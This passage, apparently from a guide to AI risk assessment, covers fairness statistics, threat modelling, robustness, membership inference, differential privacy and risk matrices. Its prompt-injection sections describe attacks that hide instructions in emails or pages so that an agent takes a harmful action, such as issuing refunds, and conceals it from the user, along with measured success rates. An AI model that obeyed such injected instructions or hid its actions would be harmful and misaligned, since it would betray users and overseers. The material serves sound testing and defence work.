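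Ferrara and colleagues replace the threshold with a test of whether the interval excludes zero. This also shows when a group is too small to test. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can find a disadvantage. They are less careful about the American four-fifths rule, which they treat as a 20-point threshold on the gap between acceptance rates, when the rule applies to their ratio. If a tool accepts 10% of men and 5% of women, the gap is only 5 points, but women's acceptance rate is half of men's, well below four fifths.

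A significance test puts the burden of proof on the group that may be worse off. A developer who tests fewer people is less likely to find a significant difference, and could pass an audit that way. The team can reverse the burden by stating the largest gap it would accept and requiring the whole interval for the gap to lie within that limit. In the staged test, the interval runs from about −1 to +6 points, so the detector would fail a limit of 3 points until the team tested more people.

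Fairness results near a limit can also change with numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* compared verdicts for the same models run with different settings. The pass mark was a gap of 5 points. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained that mark changed, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The verdicts share records and the comparison was not planned in advance, so the exact proportions mean little, but a team should be wary of any pass that a rounding difference could reverse.

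### Combined groups and repeated comparisons

A detector may serve women and older people well and still fail older women, so auditors also test combinations of attributes. The number of groups then grows quickly. COMPAS has six categories of race, three of age and two of sex. Counting each category, each pair and each triple gives up to 83 groups. If the model treated all of them equally and an auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, about four would appear to have a significant gap by chance.

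The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each group is tested at 0.06%. This makes real gaps harder to find. With 200 people and a comparison miss rate of 5%, the lowest miss rate the test could reliably detect rises from about 10% to about 13%. A sensible compromise is to name a few groups in advance for which the hazard analysis gives a specific reason for concern, such as wheelchair users, and treat the rest as a search for leads to test again on new data. If the team repeats the search on every new version of the detector, it has to count those comparisons as well.

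Developers who try to remove every gap they observe can sacrifice accuracy to correct differences that are only noise, which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls fairness overfitting. The paper proposes a training method, SAFER, that penalises a gap more heavily when the evidence for it is stronger. On sparse combined groups, SAFER gave a better trade-off between fairness and predictive performance than the methods it was compared with.

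The same work introduces a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A gap of 12 points with an interval from 3 to 21 scores 3, and a gap whose interval includes zero scores 0. The score is helpful for deciding what to correct, but it is dangerous to use as proof that a model is fair, because splitting the same test data into smaller and smaller groups widens the intervals and moves the average score towards zero, however unfair the model is.

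*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) points out that most methods produce an interval for the gap but don't show whether a team should fix it, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. For the 14 missed wheelchair users, collecting more data would be the right response to the question of unfairness, but the evidence of a safety problem is already strong enough to act on without waiting for more.

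### Biased labels

All these measures treat the labels as correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women at a company are good at their jobs, but managers rated all the men as good and only 60 of the women. A hiring tool trained on those ratings accepts 90% of people like those the managers rated as good and 10% of people like the other 40 women. By the managers' ratings, it accepts 90% of both good men and good women, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. In reality, it accepts 90% of good men but only 58% of good women (54 + 4 out of every 100), so the gap is 32 points.

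More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. The team needs labels that don't share the bias, such as grades from assessors who review work samples without knowing who produced them. The labels for the yard images have a similar problem. If the labelers overlook somebody in dark clothing, the test counts the detector as correct when it also misses that person. Staged encounters avoid this because the testers know where everyone is standing.

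### Fairness measures that conflict

A team can't always satisfy every measure at once. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 that for a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend,

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t,

where p is the share of the group who do reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who do, and t is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. Suppose v is 80% and t is 70% in two groups, so a flag means the same thing in both and the tool catches reoffenders equally well. If half of the first group reoffends, the tool wrongly flags 17.5% of those who don't. If a fifth of the second group reoffends, it wrongly flags only 4.4%. A developer can equalise the false-positive rates only by making v or t unequal, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no errors.

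The main dispute over the COMPAS risk scores was about which measure of fairness to use. The developer stressed that a score meant much the same for Black and white defendants, while ProPublica stressed that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely to get a high score than white defendants who didn't. Both statements could be true. The team therefore has to choose a measure that fits the harm at stake and record the choice before seeing the results, since somebody who calculates all the measures can usually find one that looks good.

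### Listing the threats

Threat modelling covers what somebody could do on purpose, whereas hazard analysis mostly covers accidents. The team first identifies the component's assets. *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems* (Ekeh, 2026) lists the model, the systems that train and run it, and the interface that receives inputs. The data, embeddings (numerical representations of data) and intellectual property that these systems hold are also assets. The team then identifies the entry points, which for the yard detector include a contractor's training images, the labelling service, a downloaded network, software updates and the scene in front of the camera.

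STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, names six kinds of threat to look for at each point. Security researchers have adapted it to machine learning by also applying it to training data and models. The examples below are invented.

| Threat | Yard detector | Customer service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A device feeds recorded images to the network in place of the camera's | A customer poses as somebody else |
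| Tampering | A contractor labels people in one kind of jacket as background | Somebody alters the refund policy that the assistant retrieves |
| Repudiation | No log shows who replaced the model | Nobody can prove who approved a refund |
| Information disclosure | An outsider learns whose images were in the training data | The assistant reveals another customer's address |
| Denial of service | A bright light in the lens keeps the vehicle stopped | A flood of long messages exhausts the budget |
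| Elevation of privilege | A downloaded model file runs its own code on the vehicle | An email causes the assistant to issue refunds |

The patterned jacket fits this list badly because the attacker stands in front of the camera without breaking into anything. Two catalogues of attacks on AI fill such gaps. MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit research organisation, describes attackers' tactics and techniques, with case studies. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection first in the 2025 edition. Neither catalogue gives the likelihood of an attack on a particular product.

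The team then describes each attacker in enough detail to test the attack. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, recommend stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model, a "grey-box" attacker knows part of it, and a "black-box" attacker has no exact information but can still guess a good deal, such as that a vehicle's detector takes camera images. An entry for the yard might read: "A former employee wants the detector to mark nobody. They can try out patterns on a copy of the network and get a printed pattern onto workers' jackets, but they can't change the vehicle's software."

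A threat list can also be used to score systems, though the scores are weak evidence of security. Ekeh compared the public documentation of eight language-model systems with a set of security requirements, and all eight scored in the lowest band, below 40% coverage. When Ekeh added suitable controls to the analysis, all eight moved to the highest band. The first result is useful to a buyer because it shows that the documents omit a lot, but the systems may have safeguards that the documents don't describe. The second result is based on planned controls that nobody had tested by attacking the systems.

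### Two measures of robustness

Suppose the team allows small changes to an image, such as altering each pixel by up to 2%. It can measure robustness in two ways, where x is a random test image, y its correct label, f the network and δ a change within the allowed range:

share of changes that cause an error = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y), with δ chosen at random

worst-case error = P(at least one allowed δ gives f(x + δ) ≠ y)

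If one change in a million makes the network miss a person in a certain image, random dirt on the lens will almost never cause the miss, but an attacker who searches may find such a change. For that image, the first measure gives a failure rate of 0.000001 and the second records a failure. If one change in ten caused a miss, the second measure would be the same, although the vehicle would be far more dangerous in ordinary driving. A team worried about an attacker needs the second measure. The cell-based reliability model of Dong and colleagues uses the first, which is right for accidental variation as long as the random changes resemble real ones.

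Testers can rarely calculate the worst-case error exactly. An attack algorithm can show that a harmful change exists by finding one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the image is safe. Mathematical verification can prove that no allowed change alters the answer. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images and verification proves 50 of the others safe, the worst-case error is between 30% and 50%, because the remaining 20 images may or may not be safe. Even a complete proof covers only the allowed changes, and a printed jacket changes some pixels by much more than 2%.

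### What an attack success rate measures

For language models, testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate estimates a quantity that depends on a stated threat model, including the attacker's goals, resources and number of tries, and on how success is defined. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities.

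More tries alone can greatly raise an attack's measured success rate. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an earlier study had credited a new attack with 89% success and an older one with 31%, but the new attack had 392 tries per request while the older one was judged on a single response. They also asked a Llama 2 model the same harmful questions 50 times each, using no special technique, at a setting that makes answers more varied. The model complied at least once with 83% of the questions. The best technique in another study had achieved 88%, so most of its apparent success could have come from repetition.

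Errors in judging also distort the attack success rate, just as a grader's errors distort an accuracy score. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. The attack goals also need checking, because some may be harmless. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

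Even a perfectly measured success rate gives only the chance that a particular kind of attack succeeds once somebody tries it, not the chance that somebody will try. Suppose 0.1% of attempts against the refund assistant succeed. If ten people a year try, the company can expect one success in a century. If one person writes a script that tries 50,000 times, it can expect about 50. The number of attempts also depends on the success rate, because attackers return to whatever works and share it with others. A team can estimate how often a detector will encounter people by counting the people in a yard, but it can't count future attackers in a comparable way.

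### Testing for prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a language model will process, such as an email or a web page. To test the refund assistant, testers would plant such instructions in customers' emails and record whether the assistant issues a refund it shouldn't. The report should state what the simulated attacker knows and controls, how many tries they get, which safeguards are running and how the testers recognise a successful attack.

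*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. A program checked for the action, and a language model scored the concealment. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

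Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. But participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and the success rate among these was 12.8%, four times as high. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Those conditions favour the attacker, but the result isn't an upper bound, because it averages over people with very different skills and a more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

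Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports on tests of its Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 models. Gray Swan, a security company, built an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects incoming content for injected instructions. These are the success rates with the models' reasoning switched on.

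| Model | First attacker, share of attempts | First attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, share of attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, share of attempts with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% |

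A buyer who saw only the first attacker's results would have chosen Opus 5 over Fable 5.1, but the stronger attacker's results reverse that order. A low success rate may reflect the attacker's weakness more than the model's robustness. The usual calculation puts an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate after 200 failed attempts, but this bound applies only to further attempts by the same attacker under the same conditions. A tester can at least check that the attack works by first running it on a model known to be vulnerable.

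Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used to score it. Real attackers don't know the target setup so well, and repeated attempts may get them detected. On a different benchmark, made of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models in competitions, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The 0.1% and 57% figures come from tests with different attackers, so a team should ask which attacker its users are likely to face rather than treat either figure as the model's overall vulnerability.

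Success rates per attempt and per scenario also measure different things. If every scenario had been equally easy for the first attacker, a success rate of 2.7% per attempt against Opus 5 would have produced at least one success in almost all 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 27, so some scenarios were much more vulnerable than others. Rates per scenario are also imprecise when there are few scenarios. VentureBeat reported from an earlier system card that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. The second figure matches 11 successes in 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later test of this kind used 14 scenarios. A result of 11 out of 14 has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 95%.

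In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many models, a language model judged that 19.6% of attacks had succeeded, while a rule-based check found that 15.4% had. Where a team can check what actually happened, such as whether money left the account, it should prefer that to a model's judgment. Testers should also record whether the user's own task succeeded, because an attack can prevent a legitimate task, such as a refund, even when the model doesn't follow the injected instructions. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in only 8.4% of runs, but its rate of completed tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

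### Membership inference

A language-model agent can leak private data that it has access to while working. Prompt injection tests cover part of this risk. For example, the competition benchmark in Anthropic's 2026 results includes attempts to extract private data. A model can also leak information about its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a person's record tries to find out whether the training data included it. If a hospital trained a tumour detector only on cancer patients, finding out that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

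The attack works because a model usually fits its training examples slightly better than new ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues turned this into a strong test:

1. The tester trains many models of the same kind, each on a random half of the available data, so that any given record is in the training data of about half of them.
2. For each record, the tester compares the models' errors on it when it was in the training data with their errors when it wasn't.
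3. The tester then measures the real model's error on the record and calculates which of the two groups it resembles more, and by how much.

The test has to use members and non-members of the same kind. If the yard's training images come from summer and the comparison images from winter, an attack can score well by detecting snow, without using any information from the model.

Average accuracy is a bad summary of a membership inference attack's results because it can hide how reliably the attack identifies some members. Suppose a test has 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. One attack labels 101 people as members and is right about 100 of them. It finds 1% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but if it treats everyone else as a non-member, its overall accuracy is 50.5%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. A second attack finds 60% of members but also mislabels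 40% of non-members, for an accuracy of 60%. Only 60% of the people it labels as members are members, whereas the first attack exposes 100 people almost with certainty.

Testers therefore report the share of members an attack finds (the true-positive rate) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. Measuring such low rates requires many non-members. With 1,000 non-members, a single false positive gives a rate of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%, testers need about 30,000 non-members and no false positives.

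Large language models are harder to attack this way, since they typically see each text only a few times among billions of others. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) applied Carlini's method to language models with up to a billion parameters. The attack beat chance (an AUROC of 50%), but its AUROC stayed below 70% in realistic settings. Many of its decisions about individual texts were also so sensitive to randomness in training that they were no better than a coin toss. This is reassuring about the average text, but a team can't assume the same of a small model, or of a language model that it has trained further on a few thousand customer emails.

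### Differential privacy and its audit

A failed membership test has the same weakness as any failed attack. Differential privacy offers a limit that holds against every attacker, including those who invent better methods later. A training process satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible results,

P(result from the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the second dataset) + δ.

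The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the outcome, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. The usual method limits how far any single example can move the model at each training step and then adds random noise. For membership inference, the definition implies that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

If we ignore δ, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.01% can find at most 0.03% of members when ε is 1, 0.07% when ε is 2, and about 30% when ε is 8. The last limit is a formal guarantee, but a weak one. Actual attacks may find far fewer members than these limits allow.

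The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If the yard's training set contains 500 images of the same worker and the guarantee covers single images, the limit for that worker could be as weak as 500 × ε. VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, has a guarantee with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Google found no sign that the model had memorised its training text, but a person whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection than the guarantee for a single sequence. The privacy protection also reduced the model's performance to about that of ordinary models from some five years earlier. Guarantees about training do not cover addresses that an assistant looks up while it is running.

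The proof also assumes that the code does what the mathematics says, and an audit tests this assumption. The auditor plants records in some training runs, attacks the resulting models, and rearranges the inequality to get

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate),

using a lower confidence bound for the first rate and an upper one for the second. If an attack finds at least 5% of the planted records with at most 0.5% false positives, ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. A developer who claimed an ε of 1 has made a mistake somewhere. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used such an audit to show that a published training method leaked over ten times more than its claimed ε allowed, because of an error in the code.

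An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm one. If the developer claimed an ε of 8, the result of 2.3 would be consistent with it, but so would a result of zero from a weak attack. Sample size also limits what an audit can show. With 1,000 planted records and 1,000 others, even an attack that makes no mistakes can only show that ε is at least about 5.8. The mathematical proof gives an upper limit on the leakage and the audit gives a lower one. A team needs both because a bug can invalidate the upper limit, and a weak attack can produce a lower limit far below the actual leakage.

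### When one safeguard raises another risk

Differential privacy can make a component less fair. It limits the influence of each training example, and a network that sees few wheelchair users depends heavily on those few examples to learn to recognise such users. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that private training reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others. The yard team would have to repeat its group tests after adding privacy protection, even if the overall miss rate had barely changed.

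In Anthropic's 2026 tests, a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking apparently made users more vulnerable to attack. A classifier looks for requests about cyberattacks and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was easier to manipulate. Many of the coding scenarios triggered this safeguard. In the stronger attacker's test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from its responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack.

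The size of the effect is uncertain because the classifier doesn't divert requests at random. The attacks it let through to Fable 5.1 may have been weaker than the ones it diverted. On the competition benchmark, the fallback made no measurable difference. One of 1,653 attacks succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered, and four of 5,471 succeeded when Fable 5.1 did. To measure how much risk the safeguard adds, a tester would have to run the same attacks with it on and off. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem, since the users' requests were going to a different model.

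## Scoring and comparing unlike risks

The yard team has measured a miss rate of 0.094% for people overall. For wheelchair users at the edge of the lamps' reach, it has only an interval for the miss rate, 4% to 11%. It can measure how often a printed pattern defeats the detector, but not how often anyone will wear one. For transparency, it has only the opinion that, after a collision, it would be hard to establish which model version had been running. The team can't fix everything at once and may want to give each risk a point score and sort the list, but those scores would rest on different kinds of evidence.

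### Risk priority numbers

Teams that carry out an FMEA often rank failure modes by a risk priority number, the product of occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection, each scored from 1 to 10. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) works through a simplified hospital example in which a model analyses scans and doctors then decide on treatment.

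| Cause of a wrong output | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Unstable model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The unstable model gets a 10 for detection because it could miss a tumour without anyone noticing. Putting it first is sensible, but its score of 240 has no clear meaning. The scales come from American medical physicists, and *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) lists them with percentages. The steps are very uneven. An occurrence rank of 1 means 0.01%, a 3 means 0.05%, and a 10 means more than 5%, so multiplying the ranks is not the same as multiplying the probabilities.

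Suppose two failures both have a severity of 8. The first has an occurrence of 3 and a detection rank of 3, so it happens in 0.05% of cases and goes undetected 0.5% of the time. It occurs undetected once in 400,000 cases and scores 72. The second has an occurrence of 1 (0.01%) and a detection rank of 8 (15%). It occurs undetected once in about 67,000 cases, six times as often as the first, but scores only 64.

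The same thing happens in the yard. If the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the team counts the bumper as the means of detection, the score is 4 × 10 × 4 = 160. If the bumper turns out to fail in 20% of the encounters the camera misses, instead of 1%, the score rises to 4 × 10 × 9 = 360, which is little more than double, although the injury rate has gone up twentyfold.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, also objects to the detection factor, asking why a hazard should count as less severe because somebody can detect it. Detection reduces the risk if it comes early enough, as when a doctor spots a wrong output before treatment, but not if a log reveals a missed person the next morning. Mercolli and colleagues suggest lowering the detection rank if doctors reliably catch the model's errors. Lowering it from 10 to 2 would cut the score from 240 to 48,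 so somebody should first measure how many errors the doctors catch. Mercolli and colleagues also doubt whether multiplying the three ranks is meaningful.

Adding the scores together can also make an essential check look unnecessary. Emert and colleagues had experts score 44 failure modes in proton therapy under three ways of checking treatment plans. The total score fell by 40.3% with checks of the machine's log files, 34.7% with physical measurements and 8.5% with an independent dose calculation. A hospital that kept only the method with the largest reduction would lose the dose calculation, which Emert and colleagues consider essential for catching certain errors in images, models and calculations. They warn against using the totals to justify replacing one method with another.

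### AI_TAF

Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues (2025), in *AI_TAF*, propose a scoring scheme specifically for AI systems. An assessor rates each threat from 1 to 5 on three scales and multiplies the ratings:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact.

The threat rating runs from 1 (once in ten years) to 5 (twice a year). The vulnerability rating depends on how many available safeguards are missing, and the impact rating depends on how badly the threat affects the trustworthiness characteristics. The product of the three ratings gives the risk level, which is low up to 24, medium up to 50, high up to 75, and very high above that. The assessor then lowers the risk by one level if the responsible team scores medium or higher on a maturity questionnaire, or raises it by one if the team scores lower. The assessor can also adjust the level a second time, based on how the team compares with its likely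 attackers.

A threat that occurs twice a year and does negligible damage can get the same score (5 × 4 × 1 = 20) as one that occurs once in ten years and does severe damage (1 × 4 × 5 = 20). Seralidou and colleagues say that the score only ranks risks and that people should read it together with its three parts. That is good advice, but their own example doesn't follow it. In the example, a small shop with a customer service chatbot decides to treat very high risks at once, postpone high ones for a year and accept the rest. Under that rule, the shop would accept both threats, even though one does severe damage.

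A threat that occurs once in ten years can score at most 1 × 5 × 5 = 25, the bottom of the medium band, even if it would be catastrophic and no safeguards exist. Assessors may tighten the scales for critical systems, and they would have to do so for the yard vehicle.

With bands, a small mistake can also change how a risk is handled. The published example lists the theft of the chatbot's model as 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 and labels it very high, although 32 is in the medium band. Because of this error, the shop would treat the risk immediately instead of accepting it.

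The shift for team maturity is hard to justify where the team has test results. If the detector misses 0.094% of people, that figure already reflects its developers' competence, so lowering the estimated risk because they did well on a questionnaire would count their competence twice. The shift makes more sense for risks that depend on what people will do later, such as whether anyone will notice that a camera has slipped, but Seralidou and colleagues call it a heuristic and have not yet validated the questionnaire.

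Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, criticize the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence because it leaves out correlations between its terms, which can reverse the ranking of risks. Suppose two refund assistants each face one attack a year. The first has a filter that is off 10% of the time, and attacks succeed only when it is off. The second has a weaker filter that is always on and lets 30% of attacks through. The formula gives 0.1 successful attacks a year for the first and 0.3 for the second. But if the attacker can see when the first filter is off and waits for that moment, the first assistant actually suffers one successful attack a year.

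### The Fraunhofer catalog

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) doesn't calculate a score. Usually called the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalog, it first appeared in German in 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

For each characteristic, the team first judges whether a failure could do low, medium or high damage. It drops characteristics rated low, but reliability must be rated medium or high. It divides the remaining characteristics into risk areas and sets an objective for each area, with criteria for meeting it that are numerical where possible. The team then documents its safeguards and tests, and argues area by area that it has met the criteria. It considers trade-offs between characteristics only at the end.

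A pass/fail test works well for risks without a measured rate. For transparency, the yard team could require that an engineer from another company, given only the vehicle's logs, correctly name the model version running at a given minute in ten trials out of ten. The team can then judge transparency by a test rather than by opinion, and doesn't have to decide how many missed people are equivalent to a missing log.

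The catalog sets no thresholds, since a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. A developer can therefore pass by choosing easy criteria, and two products that pass may differ greatly. The first step is also risky, because Poretschkin and colleagues say that a team can ignore fairness if the application neither processes personal data nor significantly affects its users, as may be the case in industry. A hurried team could apply this exemption to the yard vehicle, because the people it might hit are not its users, and would then never test it with wheelchair users. If the vehicle fails in two areas, the team can't tell from the criteria which to repair first.

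### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and a colour or level in each cell. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such a grid can lead to worse decisions than tossing a coin when risks become less frequent as they become more severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his argument.

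Suppose a company's matrix has two rows, divided at a 50% chance per year, and two columns, divided at a loss of 500,000 euros. A risk is low if it falls below both lines, medium if it is above only one, and high if it is above both.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss in euros | Level in the matrix | Expected yearly loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 400,000 | Low | 140,000 |
| B | 5% | 700,000 | Medium | 35,000 |

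The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is four times as large. If the chance and the loss in millions of euros add up to 0.75 for all the company's risks, as they do for A and B, then every low risk has an expected loss above 125,000 euros and every medium risk has one below it. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a low and a medium risk wrong, while random guessing would get half of them right. It is plausible that larger losses are less likely in this way, because organisations work hardest to make their worst accidents rare.

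Better colouring can't fully solve the problem. Risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards across the grid, and cells have straight sides, so the curve always cuts through some of them. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) considers three rules: risks in the top level must always be worse than those in the bottom one, small changes must not cause a jump between these levels, and colours must be as consistent as possible. On a three-by-three grid with evenly divided scales, these rules allow only one three-colour pattern. Its whole bottom row is green, so a disaster in the rarest category is always green. According to an article in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, most of the papers in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently.

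Many teams use scales on which each step is ten times the last. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) does this for likelihood. Such scales separate rare events much better, but if severity also rises tenfold per step, two risks in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data. In a separate reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the example in Cox's paper had badly defined consequences and almost no description of the likelihood levels. Clear definitions would reduce disagreement about where a risk belongs, but they wouldn't help with A and B, because both have exact figures.

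Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The severe infections were rare and the common ones mild, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones, although the low risks varied a thousandfold. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented infections that fitted the same trend. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. However, the test was easy because the matrix rated only two infections as medium and none as high.

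Checking a score against later outcomes would be a stronger defence. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple linear scores can beat intuition if validated this way. Taggart and Wilke's *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework for issuing warnings from matrices that includes a consistent way of evaluating them. Weather forecasters soon find out whether a storm arrived, but the yard team would wait years for enough injuries to check its matrix, so it should use one only to start a discussion.

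### Expected loss with ranges

Krisper recommends replacing ranks with real quantities. The team estimates a plausible range for how often each event happens and how much harm it does, then multiplies the two. These invented figures are for the customer service assistant.

| Risk | Events per year | Loss per event in euros | Expected yearly loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer relies on a wrong refund answer | 20 to 30 | 50 to 150 | 1,000 to 4,500 |
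| Assistant reveals an address | 0.1 to 2 | 5,000 to 50,000 | 500 to 100,000 |
| Attacker obtains a refund | 0.01 to 50 | 100 to 400 | 1 to 20,000 |

The ranges overlap, so the order of the risks is uncertain, which a single score for each risk would have hidden. Monte Carlo simulation can measure this uncertainty by drawing random values from each range many times. If the values are drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, revealing addresses costs more than wrong answers in about 84% of draws. The table also shows what to investigate. For attacks, nearly all the uncertainty is in the number of events, so a better estimate of the loss per refund would hardly help.

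Using real units still requires value judgements. In the blood data, Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the TT virus, which needs little or no treatment, a severity of 10. Because the TT virus was common, its calculated risk was 30 times that of HIV. If they had judged HIV to be a million times as bad as the TT virus instead of 10,000 times, HIV would have had the higher risk. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that the distance between psychological, financial and physical harms may not be meaningful, and asks people only to rank harms by severity. That is easier to agree on, but a ranking alone can't show whether a hundred minor harms are worse than one severe one.

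Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, adds that risk also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. In an earthquake example, Wall simulates the cost of damage and then applies a curve that describes how people feel about gains and losses. If the decision maker sees any cost above 20 units as a loss, the risk is significant. If that threshold is above about 27.8, the risk is not significant, even though the simulated costs are the same.

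Such a curve may suit an organisation risking its own money, but it is a bad way to weigh injuries to other people. With the exponent of 0.7 that Wall uses for losses, ten deaths would count as only about five times as bad as one (10⁰·⁷ ≈ 5), and the people in the yard would have had no say in it.

### Asking experts

Where there is no data, people have to estimate the ranges, and they are poor at judging small probabilities. Wall reports that people treat anything below about 5% as zero, which would include nearly every probability in the yard's fault tree. Specialists make mistakes too. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* gives everyday examples to help assessors picture each likelihood level, and places rolling a double six three times in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, when the true chance is 1 in 46,656. It helps to ask for counts instead of probabilities, such as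 how many times the bumper would fail in 1,000 wet stops.

Calibration questions are a way of finding out whose estimates deserve trust. The best-known version is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician. In a simplified form for the yard, it would go like this:

1. The organiser prepares about 20 questions whose answers are known to the organiser but not to the experts, such as how often the bumper stopped a vehicle last year.
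2. Each expert privately gives a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time.
3. The organiser counts how many ranges contain the true answer. A well-calibrated expert should manage about 18. If somebody manages only 11, their ranges are almost certainly too narrow, since bad luck alone would do this less than once in 10,000 times.
4. The experts then estimate the unknown quantity, and the organiser gives more weight to those whose ranges were both accurate and narrow.

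Narrowness matters because an expert can always be right by answering "between 0% and 100%", which is useless. The method is reliable only to the extent that the practice questions resemble the real one, since someone who knows a lot about bumpers may know nothing about attackers. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' forecasts of political events and conflicts were slightly less useful than random guesses.

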